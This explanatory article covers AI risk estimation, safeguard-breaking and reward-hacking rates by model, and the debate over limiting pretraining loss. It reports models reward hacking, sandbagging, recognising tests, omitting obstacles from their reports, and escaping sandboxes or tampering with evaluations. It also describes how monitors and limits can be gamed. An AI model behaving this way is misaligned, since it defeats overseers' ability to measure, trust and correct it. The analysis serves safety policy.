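expected harm = N × s × c × d × H

N is the number of attempts, s is the share that get past the model's safeguards, c is the chance that the chain of steps succeeds, d is the chance that society's defences fail to stop the attack, and H is the average harm from a successful attack. Capability tests mainly help estimate c.

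Suppose A's developer restricts who can use it, while anyone can download B's weights. These invented figures show how much the other factors can matter:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that get past safeguards | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that the chain succeeds | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Chance that society's defences fail | 50% | 50% |
| **Expected successful attacks per year** | **0.12** | **17.5** |

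B leads to about 146 times as many successful attacks as A, although A is better at carrying out the attack alone.

The effectiveness of safeguards varies widely among real models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, includes a November 2026 competition in which people tried to break models' safeguards. Participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 157,308 of them (2.8%). The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker has to do more than get past the safeguards, but a low success rate is less reassuring when attackers can easily try many times.

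The number of copies also matters. If 50 independent copies of B each tried the four-step attack once, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. Copies of one model often share weaknesses, so the true figure could be much lower. But copies can also divide the work and share what they learn. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* reports that in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of OpenAI agents coordinated through a package manager, a tool for installing software. A test of a single agent would not measure this ability.

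Society's defences can lower the risk without any change to the model. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) made societal resilience a research priority in its own right because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Its proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA and patching software faster. Defenders have an advantage when an attack has several necessary steps, because they only have to block one. If an attack requires five flaws and defenders have a 30% chance of fixing each one in time, all five will remain open only 17% of the time.

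A capability can help both attackers and defenders. The Singapore Consensus reports that new models increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. These discoveries make the software safer only if defenders fix the flaws before attackers use them.

### Propensity does not follow capability

How often an AI system attempts harm on its own initiative depends on its propensity to do so. In December 2026, Gray Swan published results on one propensity, reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task properly. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. The table combines figures from the tracker with others that iAfrica reported from the same test.

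| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, took the top seven places, so more capable models might simply cheat less. Anthropic's own tests partly support this. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that the company's automated misalignment score (lower is better) falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models get larger. Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of tests makes this pattern harder to interpret.

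Capability doesn't predict how often a particular model cheats. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its highest effort setting and ties with its main rivals one setting lower. Yet it cheated about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's test.

The ranking of models also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 39%. Any OpenAI model in that comparison must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time, whereas OpenAI's models did best on Gray Swan's test. Newer models may explain some of this difference, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 after those results.

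How often a model cheats also gives little indication of how serious its cheating is. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) argues that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. A weak model that fakes answers in half its tasks might do less damage than a stronger one that cheats in one task in a hundred by breaking into another company's computers.

GPT-6.2 Astra may also cheat more often in ordinary use than the figure of 0.8% suggests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi points out that OpenAI found more signs of the model recognising tests than with GPT-6 Astra. The model was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, a behaviour that a test of reward hacking may not detect. thezvi warns users to watch for reward hacking, but this is a commentator's judgement rather than a measured rate.

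### Why averages are a poor guide to rare disasters

An average cheating rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the model cheats 0.8% of the time in every scenario, or that it cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the others. The second case is much more worrying if that one scenario resembles work on a power grid.

*PropensityBench*, a test of 2025 models, shows how much conditions can change a result. It gives AI agents a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful one that works, then increases the pressure to finish the task. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate of harmful choices without pressure, 2.2%, but that its rate rose to 10.5% under maximum pressure. The rate reached 40.3% when the harmful tool also had a harmless-sounding name, although the researchers had told the models about its consequences.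 An assessor who tested o3 only without pressure would have missed most of this harmful behavior. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%, slightly more than the 75.2% of Qwen 3 8B, a far smaller model.

Averages work reasonably well for common, limited harms such as small frauds, because a test can include many of them, but they work badly when one rare event causes most of the damage. Suppose 999 incidents in every 1,000 cost $1,000 each and the other costs $1 billion. The true average is about $1 million. An evaluator who observed 100 incidents would have about a 90% chance of seeing only small ones, and would then estimate the average at $1,000, which is about a thousand times too low.

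A clean test result does not give the size of the risk either. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. If people ran the model a million times a day, that limit would still allow up to about 3,000 incidents daily. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles ordinary use and that the model behaves the same way in both. In September 2026, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which explains that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

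Tests give only a lower bound on the worst case. Further testing may raise that bound, but it can't rule out something worse.

### A general score as an early warning

Threat chains and tests for particular skills cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Pachocki argues for a general measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* partly for this reason. He warns that today "we may not be testing for" the capabilities he expects next. A large change in a general score could prompt developers to look for new dangers before anyone has written a test for them.

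Past capabilities were unpredictable, which is a good reason to doubt any fixed list of dangers. For the same reason, developers can't use a general score to work out what to look for or how much harm to expect.

The warning is useful only under certain conditions. First, the dangerous skill has to come with a broad improvement in capability. The strong correlations between benchmarks suggest that this will often happen, but specialised training could give a model such a skill while barely changing its general score. In the earlier example, B became twice as likely to complete the attack although its average score rose by only 0.025.

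The score also has to reflect improvements from whatever kind of training produced them. A warning system based on pretraining loss would have responded to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable o3. A capability index would have shown o3's improvement, but only after OpenAI had trained the model and tested it on enough benchmarks. Developers who want an early warning need to track both pretraining loss and a capability index.

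Finally, the warning has to come early enough for developers to act on it, and they need precautions that work even when they don't know what the danger is. They can isolate the model, limit internal access to it, protect its weights, monitor it more closely and search widely for unexpected abilities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release as a research priority, so developers can't yet assume that such a search would find everything important.

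The case of Claude Mythos Preview is a partial test of the early-warning argument. The model's jump above the trend on Anthropic's index would have been a reasonable signal to investigate further, but the jump equaled only about five months of ordinary progress. Anthropic needed cyber tests to discover that the model's hacking skills were serious enough to restrict its release.

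## Shared tests and shared limits between developers

Anthropic could choose its own tests for Mythos Preview because it alone decided whether to release the model. Developers who want to compare their models, or promise one another to stay below a certain capability level, need results that all of them accept. They have to agree on how to measure capabilities, and if they want a shared limit, they also have to agree on which score is too high, who checks it, and what has to happen before anyone may exceed the limit.

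### What a shared test has to hold equal

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers compare a new model with one they have already assessed. It recommends benchmarks that track broader capabilities, can still distinguish between the strongest models, and give similar results when testers reword the questions. For example, a tester might ask how to make a compound and then ask for the procedure for making it, to check that the score doesn't depend on one phrasing.

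These precautions are fairly easy to take when one company compares two of its own models, but companies that want to compare their models with each other's have more to agree on.

| Condition | What developers would have to agree on |
|---|---|
| Questions | An outside body keeps them secret and replaces them regularly |
| Harness | Every model runs in the same software, and testers also report its best result in any software |
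| Elicitation | Testers spend the same staff time, computing and further training on each model |
| Safeguards | Testers switch them off to measure capability, and count any remaining refusals separately |
| Human comparison | The same kind of people do the tasks, with the same tools and time |
| Reporting | Results include the model version, date, settings, number of attempts, cheating and uncertainty |

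Test questions are hard to keep secret. Developers rarely let an unreleased model leave their own computers, so an outside tester usually has to send the questions to the company. The company could then save them and train its next model on them. The tester can prevent this by using new questions each time, but then has to show that the new set is as hard as the old one. Otherwise, a rise in scores might mean only that the questions got easier.

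Elicitation raises a different problem, because equal effort doesn't guarantee equal results. A company's own engineers know which prompts and settings suit its models, and an outsider with the same budget may not. The index scores that Kaplan published in December have this weakness. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, so better settings for Astra could easily have reversed the order.

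Developers wouldn't need to run the most expensive shared tests on every model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that starts with benchmark comparisons, which are often enough for models well behind the frontier. When they aren't enough, testers check whether the model can remove a particular obstacle for an attacker, such as a lack of laboratory skill. If no obstacle remains, they simulate a large part of the attack. Testers could therefore use a common benchmark to clear the weaker models from several companies and have more time for the rest, although they might wrongly clear a specialised model.

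### What joint testing has shown

Government institutes in different countries have tried to run the same tests. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean members of an international network of AI institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and faithfulness to a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results for the same model. In 2025, the network extended the exercise to AI agents, including tests on cyber tasks, and again focused on how to test models rather than on ranking them.

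These exercises are good evidence that a benchmark's name does not fully specify how a model is tested. If two institutes get different scores for one model, a similar difference between two companies' models could come entirely from the testing. A useful first step for any shared test would be for all the testers to run it on the same model and publish how much their scores vary. If those scores ranged over four points, a two-point gap between rival models would be weak evidence of a difference in capability.

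In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They mostly tested propensities, such as whether a model would flatter users or help with misuse. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests could run. OpenAI cautioned that the results were not exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had better access to them.

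One result from that exercise shows why testers need a common rule for scoring refusals. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. A model that declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 20 of the other 30 right would score higher than one that answers all 100 and gets 60 right if refusals are excluded, but lower if they count as wrong answers.

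| Measure | Cautious model | Model that always answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 questions | 20 | 60 |
| Correct share of the answers given | 67% | 60% |
| Wrong answers out of 100 questions | 10 | 40 |

The second model scores 40 points higher than the first on one measure of accuracy and 7 points lower on another. Each company could truthfully publish only the measure that favours its own model.

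Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting them. They are useful for comparison mainly because they can examine unreleased models, and an organisation that worked at several companies could run the same test in the same way at each. METR's work at Anthropic covered only one company, so it could not provide a comparison between companies.

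The access has also been narrower than the phrase "employee-like" suggests. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls the commitment excellent but argues that companies have not fully honoured it, because they want to protect their intellectual property. thezvi's *AI #197* similarly describes OpenAI's announcement as allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

Limited disclosure also leaves readers unable to settle disagreements about the results. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's internal index without its trend lines and tried other explanations. A single jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fit the points quite well, whereas METR had estimated 1.9 times. The post doesn't accuse METR of misrepresenting anything, and notes that METR could share almost none of the relevant data. But readers can't tell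 from the chart which figure is closer to the truth, and this would matter if a limit depended on the rate of progress.

### Pachocki's proposal and OpenAI's principles

In the post OpenAI published on November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposes a first limit on development, "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. They would then set another limit and milestone, and so on. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models near the limit and look for flaws in each one's safety case, and to have this ready by the time anyone first uses such a model.

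Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. The milestone concerns monitoring because companies now rely heavily on this method, which he expects to get worse as loss falls. He also expects models to become better at recognising tests and training.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, gives a feedback loop as the reason for a limit. Lower loss means a better model, better models are better at coming up with ideas, and good ideas lower the loss further. Barak doesn't think it wise for companies to race through this loop until they have models they can't monitor or control.

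OpenAI places the proposal within two principles for common standards:

- There should be limits on how much more intelligent AI systems become than people. The limits can rise as safety techniques improve and as human capabilities grow.
- Before going beyond each capability threshold, a developer should demonstrate that it has sufficient safeguards.

The two principles could lead to different decisions. If a company proved that it could monitor a new system perfectly and that the system did what its users wanted, the second principle would let the company proceed. The first might not, because OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Loss also fits the second principle better than the first. Developers can use it to compare how well base models predict text, but nobody has worked out which loss corresponds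 to a given distance from human intelligence.

OpenAI adds that the standards should accommodate different technical approaches, leave third parties few opportunities for misuse, and lead companies to apply them consistently. It accepts that interpreting them will take some judgement.

### What the proposal leaves open

Pachocki expects new capabilities in a certain range of loss, but he doesn't specify whether the limit should be at the top of that range, the bottom, or somewhere else. PYMNTS, a business news site, notes that he gave no date either. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, when critics raised problems with the measure, three OpenAI employees replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for such problems was not hard.

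The milestone is equally open to interpretation. A "successor" to today's monitors could mean that somebody has published a promising new method, or that the method works on the model in question. The second reading would need its own test. For example, developers could require a monitor to catch at least 95% of sabotage attempts planted by testers, while raising false alarms on no more than 1% of ordinary work (both numbers are invented). They would also have to decide whether a monitor that passed on one company's model would count for everyone else. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a strict milestone would make a temporary limit indefinite, and companies would be under pressure to accept a weaker milestone.

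Third, Pachocki names no verifier to adjudicate, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and they support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party oversees it.

An adjudicator would matter from the beginning, because even the choice of unit can favor one developer over another. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its models' loss per token. A naive limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit than equally good models from OpenAI. Bits per byte would correct this, but Davidmanheim also objects that a company that wants a fair rule should not leave its rivals to discover and argue for the correction.

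Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connects the proposal to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, in which companies agreed to establish safety standards. The accord might provide a place to negotiate, but it is not legally enforceable, so there would still be no verifier.

### How a limit changes the measure

Kaplan shares OpenAI's main concern. He argues that because developers are so uncertain about alignment, they must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he offers to collaborate on shared measures. But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning, as o3 demonstrated. The other two concern how developers would respond to the limit.

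Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Without a limit based on loss, a developer wants its loss to be as low as possible because lower loss usually means a better model, so its research keeps loss and capability moving together. Under such a limit, the developer still wants a better model but has a reason to report a higher loss. Historical data can't show how closely loss and capability would stay connected under a limit, because the companies that produced it didn't have this incentive.

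In a deliberately obvious example, Larsen and colleagues describe a developer building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If the model gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, a single such token in the test text makes its loss infinite, so the model would meet any limit on how low its loss may be.

A less obvious method would be to spoil the model's probabilities slightly. Suppose a developer adds a final step that takes 5% of the probability away from the model's own predictions and spreads it over useless tokens. The correct token then gets about 95% of its former probability, so the loss rises by

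−log(0.95) = 0.051 nats per token

A model with a true loss of 0.69 would have a measured loss of about 0.74. Its most likely next token would usually stay the same, and the developer could remove the extra step after the measurement. An auditor could easily find the extra step by inspecting the code, but not from the final figure alone.

Developers could also raise the loss without setting out to cheat. 机器之心 lists several of Kaplan's examples, including changing how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, and leaving the test text in a format the model rarely sees. Larsen and colleagues also list training on multiple tokens at once and changing the tokenizer. There may be good technical reasons for any of these choices. An auditor would have to consider the company's motives as well as the mathematics to decide whether it would have made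 the same choice without the limit.

Kaplan argues that worsening the loss costs a company almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low loss, whereas lowering a capability index score would require making the product worse or misreporting the result, which auditors can detect more easily. This is a real but limited advantage for the index, because a company can also lower its score by testing an unchanged product with less computing or a poor harness. GPT-6 Astra scores 14 points lower on the Artificial Analysis index at its lowest effort setting than at its highest. Kaplan's argument therefore depends on the auditors choosing the test settings. The commercial deterrent is also absent for unreleased research models, which have no customers.

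Critics disagree about how easily developers could manipulate loss. Stein-Perlman thinks it would surely be easy to raise loss while barely harming useful capabilities. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to distort than most plausible alternatives, but concedes that deliberate sabotage on a particular dataset would be trivial. A company would need a better model or a leaked test to report a very low loss on secret text, but it could stay above a limit just by making its model look worse. Stein-Perlman's view is therefore more convincing for the use that Pachocki proposes.

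Larsen and colleagues suggest having technical auditors read the pretraining code and datasets and, if necessary, train the model further to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. In the example of the spoiled probabilities, a short period of ordinary training would restore most of the lost accuracy, and the sudden improvement would expose the deception. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice egregious cases and developers to amend the standard over time.

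### Whether a limit on loss would make models less safe

Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies could legally work around a limit on pretraining. They would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, and might build smaller, cheaper base models and train them much more afterwards. They could even move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply.

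Kaplan thinks more intense reinforcement learning may be riskier than building stronger base models. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic rewards. If one environment has a faulty reward, a model can learn reward hacking, and more intense training can strengthen the habit. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan connects some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. He finds that stronger base models tend to generalise better from training that teaches them good behaviour.

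Kaplan's evidence is that Anthropic's misalignment scores fell across four models as their base models got larger. All four entered post-training in the same batch, so differences in that training are a less likely explanation. He calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2, the largest, also scored highest on awareness of being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved better.

The scores also compare smaller and larger base models that went through similar later training. A developer under a limit would face a choice that this comparison doesn't test, between a large base model with moderate reinforcement learning and a smaller one that reaches about the same capability with much more of it.

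| Comparison | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Final capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four models | Varies | Similar | Varies |
| Choice under a limit on loss | Varies | More for the weaker base | Similar |

Anthropic could test Kaplan's claim by training two such models to the same index score and comparing their misalignment in situations the models did not recognise as tests. Until someone does this, his account of faulty rewards is a plausible but untested reason for concern about Pachocki's proposal.

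OpenAI makes a serious counterargument that a better base model can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for chain-of-thought monitors to read. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts the evidence for this. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do a wider range of tasks without a chain of thought, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling what its chain of thought contains when asked to.

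Kaplan replies that developers can also use stronger models as monitors. According to IT之家, he says these monitors could catch acts such as an agent breaking out of its protected environment or tampering with an evaluation. These acts leave traces even if the agent never writes down its plan. A model that deliberately underperforms is harder to catch this way, because its wrong answers can look like honest mistakes. Its underperformance would also corrupt the capability scores that Kaplan prefers.

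Both companies could be right about the risks they describe. A limit on loss might keep models' reasoning readable for longer while encouraging reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produces cheating. Developers could avoid this by limiting reinforcement learning too, but they have no measure equivalent to loss for setting that limit.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and combine it with several other measures, according to 机器之心 and IT之家:

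- a capability index such as the ECI, measured after all training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved
- embedded outside evaluators who can test unreleased models
- a delay between training a frontier model and using it to develop the next one

The monitoring tests most closely match OpenAI's own aim, since OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability. Developers who want to stop when they can no longer monitor a model could test for that directly instead of using the loss to guess when it will happen. However, they must build the model before they can test it. They could use the loss to predict when to prepare the test, and the result could determine whether they may continue.

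Before Kaplan's article, thezvi had complained that Anthropic had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Kaplan has since named several, but IT之家's summary gives no numerical limit for any of them, so a rival developer could not yet tell from the summary which results would require it to stop.

Anthropic has begun a version of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and also wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

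dprkay cites a recent rate of 29 index points a year from METR's chart. At that rate, Anthropic's best models gain roughly 1.1 points in 14 days and 4.8 to 7.1 points in 60 to 90 days. A delay would not prevent all of those gains, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. A 14-day delay would therefore mainly provide time for testing, while the longer delay could noticeably slow the use of AI in research.

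Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't see when the 14 days begin or what the company does during them, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. An embedded evaluator could address the first problem by checking the date training ended and the records of who used the model. The second is harder to fix because a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could help both to monitor the model and to train a stronger one, so someone would have to decide whether such work counts as safety research.

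### Progress that accumulates behind a limit

A limit on models doesn't stop companies from discovering better ways to train them. Larsen and colleagues use the term "overhang" for progress that a company has made but isn't yet using. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a company that respected a limit for a year could then get as much from one training run as it would have gotten from a run six times as large a year earlier. It could catch up quickly if the limit ended or it broke the agreement. A thief or a departing employee could also take the unused methods to a company that had never agreed to the limit.

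Stein-Perlman regards this as a reason not to limit models at all. He would instead limit AI research as a whole, preferably by capping compute. Kaplan's argument against compute thresholds doesn't rule out such a cap. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one training run. But that developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A cap on a company's total research compute would restrict all of these uses, which a cap on the largest training run might leave untouched.

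Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing down creates some overhang. A cap on research compute leaves chips that the company could switch back to research, and a delay before internal use leaves a finished model waiting. They think an overhang makes a limit harmful on net only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They prefer to combine a limit on loss with restrictions on research into pretraining methods. They also think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on loss would buy less time than the pretraining curve suggests.

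### What outsiders would have to verify

A company could appear to comply with a limit by reporting only some of its models, so verification starts with a complete list of large training runs. For each model, an outsider would need to confirm the measurement and check that the model the company later used is the one it submitted for testing.

To compare loss, a third party could hold a collection of private texts, as Larsen and colleagues propose, and calculate bits per byte for every company's model. They consider a shared dataset fairly easy to create. Microsoft has committed to reporting its pretraining progress on a common test set. The calculation also requires the probability each base model assigns to every token, so developers would have to run the test under supervision or give the third party access to a model they normally keep secret.

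An index is easier to verify for released models, since anyone who pays for access can run the public tests. For internal models, verification again depends on access. Verifying compute requires the least contact with the model, because an inspector can check the reported total against hardware records. The inspector would still have to check that the company had not split one training run into several smaller ones.

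Independent audits of risk reports could help, but thezvi worries that companies could write reports that satisfy the rules but reveal little, and asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they are good enough. A verifier with access to a company's computers can check a number or a date, but judging whether the company has described its risks fairly also takes expertise and the authority to demand more evidence.

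### Four possible bases for a limit

The table compares compute, loss and a capability index with a portfolio, which is a set of measures such as Kaplan's.

| Basis | Known before training ends | Hard to game | Verifiable by outsiders | Tied to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training begins | Hard to hide a large run, easy to do more with a smaller one | Yes, with hardware records | Weakly |
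| Pretraining loss | Yes, before reinforcement learning | No, without auditors who can inspect the training | With access to the base model | Weakly, because it misses later training |
| Capability index | No | Moderately, if auditors choose the settings | Easily for released models, with access for internal ones | Moderately, but it can miss specialised skills |
| Portfolio | Partly | Yes, if each measure can trigger the limit alone | With the most access | Most closely, if it includes tests of specific dangers and monitoring |

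If developers can measure a model against a limit only after training it, the limit can prevent them from using the model but not from building it. A company could measure loss repeatedly during pretraining and stop just before a limit on loss. If the limit were on an index instead, the company would discover that it had crossed the limit only once the model existed and someone could steal it. The company could forecast the final score and leave a margin, but the forecast would rely on the relationship between pretraining and later gains, which is unpredictable.

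None of the three single measures is closely tied to danger. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* observes that the same compute yields different amounts of capability depending on the kind of training. Loss has a similar problem. 机器之心 reports that METR found no acceleration in the ECI to match the faster fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026. So even among one company's models, a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in index points. An index is closer to what people can do with a model, although Kinniment and colleagues warn that skills relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

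Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many schemes for slowing development, in a statement that thezvi reproduces. thezvi adds that the figures are useful even before companies can compare them, because the path from one model to the next within a company is informative. This is a good reason to publish the figures, even if they aren't used to set limits. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind said that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. A model that predicts text well will also reproduce common mistakes. This matters less for limiting capability than for getting reliable answers, since a model can be dangerous without being accurate about everything.

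A set of several measures can cover the gaps in each one, but developers have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose four measures each miss 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, with independent errors.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if any measure is over its limit | 0.8% | 34% |
| Stop only if all four are over | 76% | 0.01% |

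If any one of the four measures can trigger a halt, a company would have to manipulate all four to get a dangerous model through. If a halt requires all four, it would need to manipulate only one. The first rule is therefore much less vulnerable to Goodhart's law, but companies would face many more unnecessary halts and might not agree to it. They could reduce the number of these halts by using the early measures only to trigger further testing, and halting only on the direct tests of dangerous skills and monitoring.

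Real measures would not fail independently. A model that recognised tests could underperform on the index, the hacking tests and the monitoring tests at once, so the share of dangerous models missed under the first rule would exceed 0.8%. Loss and compute would not depend on the model's cooperation, which is a reason to keep them in the portfolio even though neither is a good limit by itself.
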